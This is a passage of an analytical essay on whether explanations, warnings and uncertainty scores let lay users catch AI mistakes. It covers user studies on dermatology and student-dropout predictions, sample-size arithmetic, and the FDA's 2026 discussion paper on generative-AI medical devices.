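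Spillner and colleagues show why this measure may not be enough. They analysed data from 283 people on Prolific who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants decided alone, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then decided again. Some also saw an explanation as highlights, a bar chart or text.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. Following the AI every time would have given 73%, so there is no sign that participants improved on its advice overall. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. One explanation contained a hidden instruction, which 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed, though the case was easy and the AI's answer matched everyone's first answer.

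People also took about 46% less time over their final decision when the AI agreed with them. This saves effort, but makes someone who shares the AI's mistake especially unlikely to notice it. Asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer can alert them to a disagreement, but doesn't help them catch shared mistakes. Everyone in this analysis decided first, so it can't show whether doing so helped.

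### Telling users about a model's limits

A developer can also warn users about what the model does badly. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 UK participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a heatmap, a score for how likely a melanoma was, and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data.

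The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. One had no example predictions, and the other four each had two. In the fullest version, participants also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the model's prediction a lot. For each image, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The averages in this table are derived from the published statistical models, before corrections for differences between participants.

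| Introduction | Trust (0–100) | Estimated accuracy (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67 | 69 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 | 73 |
| One of each | 71 | 72 |
| One of each, plus the warning | 73 | 75 |

People who received the warning had also seen two examples, so the fairer comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of examples without the warning. The warned group trusted the model only 2 to 3 points more, and the difference was not significant. They trusted it about 6 points more than people who saw no examples, but the examples themselves may explain part of that gap. The experiment gives no sign that the warning made people more cautious, and only weak evidence that it raised trust, perhaps because people took it as a sign of honesty.

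More trust can be an improvement if people trusted the model too little before. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the model's performance, including its accuracy on the images each person saw. The fullest introduction and the one without examples differed significantly on only some of these measures, so it is unclear whether the warning brought trust closer to the right level.

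They also report that participants' trust did not become more accurate over the 15 images, as one would expect, since participants never learned which predictions were right. The researchers conclude that the images people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand. The set of images explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust was from the model's measured performance, and the introduction about 3%. But measured performance differed between the sets, so the set would have affected this distance even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

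The largest limitation is that participants made no decisions about the lesions. A person can give a model a lower rating and still follow its advice, as the readers of research papers in the *PaperTrail* experiment seem to have done. Warnings are easy to add, and users are entitled to know a model's limits, but a developer can't count a warning as a safeguard without testing whether it changes what people do.

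### Showing uncertainty, withholding answers and referring users

An uncertainty score is useful only if the model is wrong more often when the score indicates high uncertainty, and if users know how to respond. In the fact-checking experiment with evidence boxes, people followed high-certainty verdicts more often even though certainty didn't predict whether a verdict was right. Ventura and colleagues included some predictions with conflicting scores, such as 98 for melanoma and 11 for reliability. A lay user has little basis for deciding which number matters more. All participants in their study saw the reliability score, so the study doesn't show whether the score helped.

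The product can instead act on the score itself and withhold its answer when the score is low. The results of the skin experiment give a rough idea of the benefit. With free text, lay people gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. Suppose an app receives 1,000 photographs and is right on 90% of the 800 that resemble its training data, but on only 50% of the other 200:

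familiar photographs: 800 × (0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 21.1) ÷ 100 ≈ 80 more correct answers

unfamiliar photographs: 200 × (0.5 × 13.4 − 0.5 × 21.1) ÷ 100 ≈ 8 fewer correct answers

Answering every time would add about 72 correct answers, and withholding the answer on unfamiliar photographs would add about 80. This assumes that the score can pick out the unfamiliar photographs and that the effects stay the same for both kinds of photograph. It also assumes that people who get no answer judge for themselves as accurately as before, though some may think that no answer from the app means nothing is wrong.

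When the app withholds an answer, it should therefore advise the user to see a professional. Leaving that choice to users is less safe, because people in the fact-checking experiment often followed wrong verdicts when they could have asked for more research. Referring the 200 people with unfamiliar photographs would take far fewer appointments than having a doctor see all 1,000. The referral must also be to someone who is more accurate than the app, and the primary care physicians in the skin experiment rarely diagnosed the difficult photographs correctly on their own.

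Some developers might go further and let the app recommend an appointment but never label a lesion harmless. That would prevent the most dangerous kind of false reassurance, but it would also lose most of the benefit measured in the skin experiment, where the AI helped lay people almost entirely by correcting false alarms about harmless moles. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how many melanomas the app misses and how long people wait for a doctor.

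### When unsupervised use can be justified

Lay people often have no expert to ask. Without an app, someone who would have to wait months for a dermatologist may have only a web search or their own guess. People in the skin experiment did better with the AI than alone, and people in Google's survey identified far more conditions correctly with AI predictions than with a web search. Keeping these tools from everyone without a doctor could do more harm than the tools' mistakes.

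This argument depends on the model's accuracy, and lay people in the skin experiment also improved when they saw only the AI's answer. An explanation counts as oversight only if it helps someone stop the model's mistakes. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *f* the share of its wrong answers that users follow:

mistakes that get through = (1 − *a*) × *f*

If a model is right 90% of the time, experts who follow half of its wrong answers accept a mistake in 5% of cases, and lay users who follow 80% of them accept one in 8%. If a persuasive explanation raises that 80% to 90%, lay users accept a mistake in 9% of cases, even if their overall accuracy rises because they also accept more right answers. The product may still be worth having, but its developer should describe it as unsupervised advice from a model with a known error rate.

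Experts miss many errors too, so this standard could be unfair. A fairer test would compare lay users with expert review as it really happens, including its mistakes and delays. But experts' errors don't justify assuming that an explanation does the same job as expert review.

### What evidence a developer should provide

The FDA is considering what to require for medical devices that use generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not guidance or policy. The agency took comments until October 19, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it received hundreds. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper suggests that products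 for patients may need tighter controls, because people with limited expertise may not recognise errors.

The paper also outlines a test of competence that Digital Health Insights compares to a doctor's board exam. It would cover areas including clinical knowledge, communication, and whether the product recognises safety problems and passes them to a person. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the proposal that developers test the final product as people will use it, not just the underlying model. This is sensible because the wording of an explanation can change what people do even if the model's answers stay the same. However, an exam for the product can't show how its users respond when it is wrong.

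A developer who wants to remove expert review could show that the model alone makes serious mistakes no more often than experts do with their current tools. This test is demanding, but a model may pass it because people working with an AI sometimes do worse than the AI alone. The evidence should come from cases like those the product will be used on, such as blurred phone pictures if people will use it at home. This argument doesn't rely on the explanation, so the developer shouldn't present the explanation as a safeguard.

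If the developer claims instead that the explanation lets lay users do the experts' checking, the developer needs evidence from lay users. A study should randomly assign lay people to see either the answer alone or the answer with the explanation, and have the usual experts review the same cases. It should report how often each group rejects wrong answers and keeps right ones, and count dangerous mistakes separately. Ratings of trust, clarity or usefulness would not be enough.

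Such a study needs many wrong answers. Suppose lay users and experts both reject 60% of them, and the developer wants to show that lay users are no more than 5 points worse. With an 80% chance of success and the usual margin of error, the number of judgments needed from each group is about:

*n* = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,500

If each person judges 12 wrong answers, that means at least 125 lay people and 125 experts. The study would actually need more, because judgments by the same person or about the same case tend to be alike. A developer who can't recruit that many experts could accept a wider margin, but should then state how many extra missed errors it allows.

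The evidence also has to stay up to date, because many products run on a general-purpose model that another company may change. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA is asking how manufacturers can detect and respond to such changes. A change could make the explanations more persuasive without making the answers more accurate, so the developer should repeat at least a smaller version of the user study after a major update.

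Covington reports that FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Complaints would be a poor way to monitor products used by lay people, because someone who is falsely reassured doesn't complain. Experts should instead review a random sample of cases, including those in which the product found nothing wrong. If they check 300 cases against reliable follow-up, such as biopsies or later examinations, and find no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes is probably below about 1%. A few specialists could do this for a product with thousands of users.
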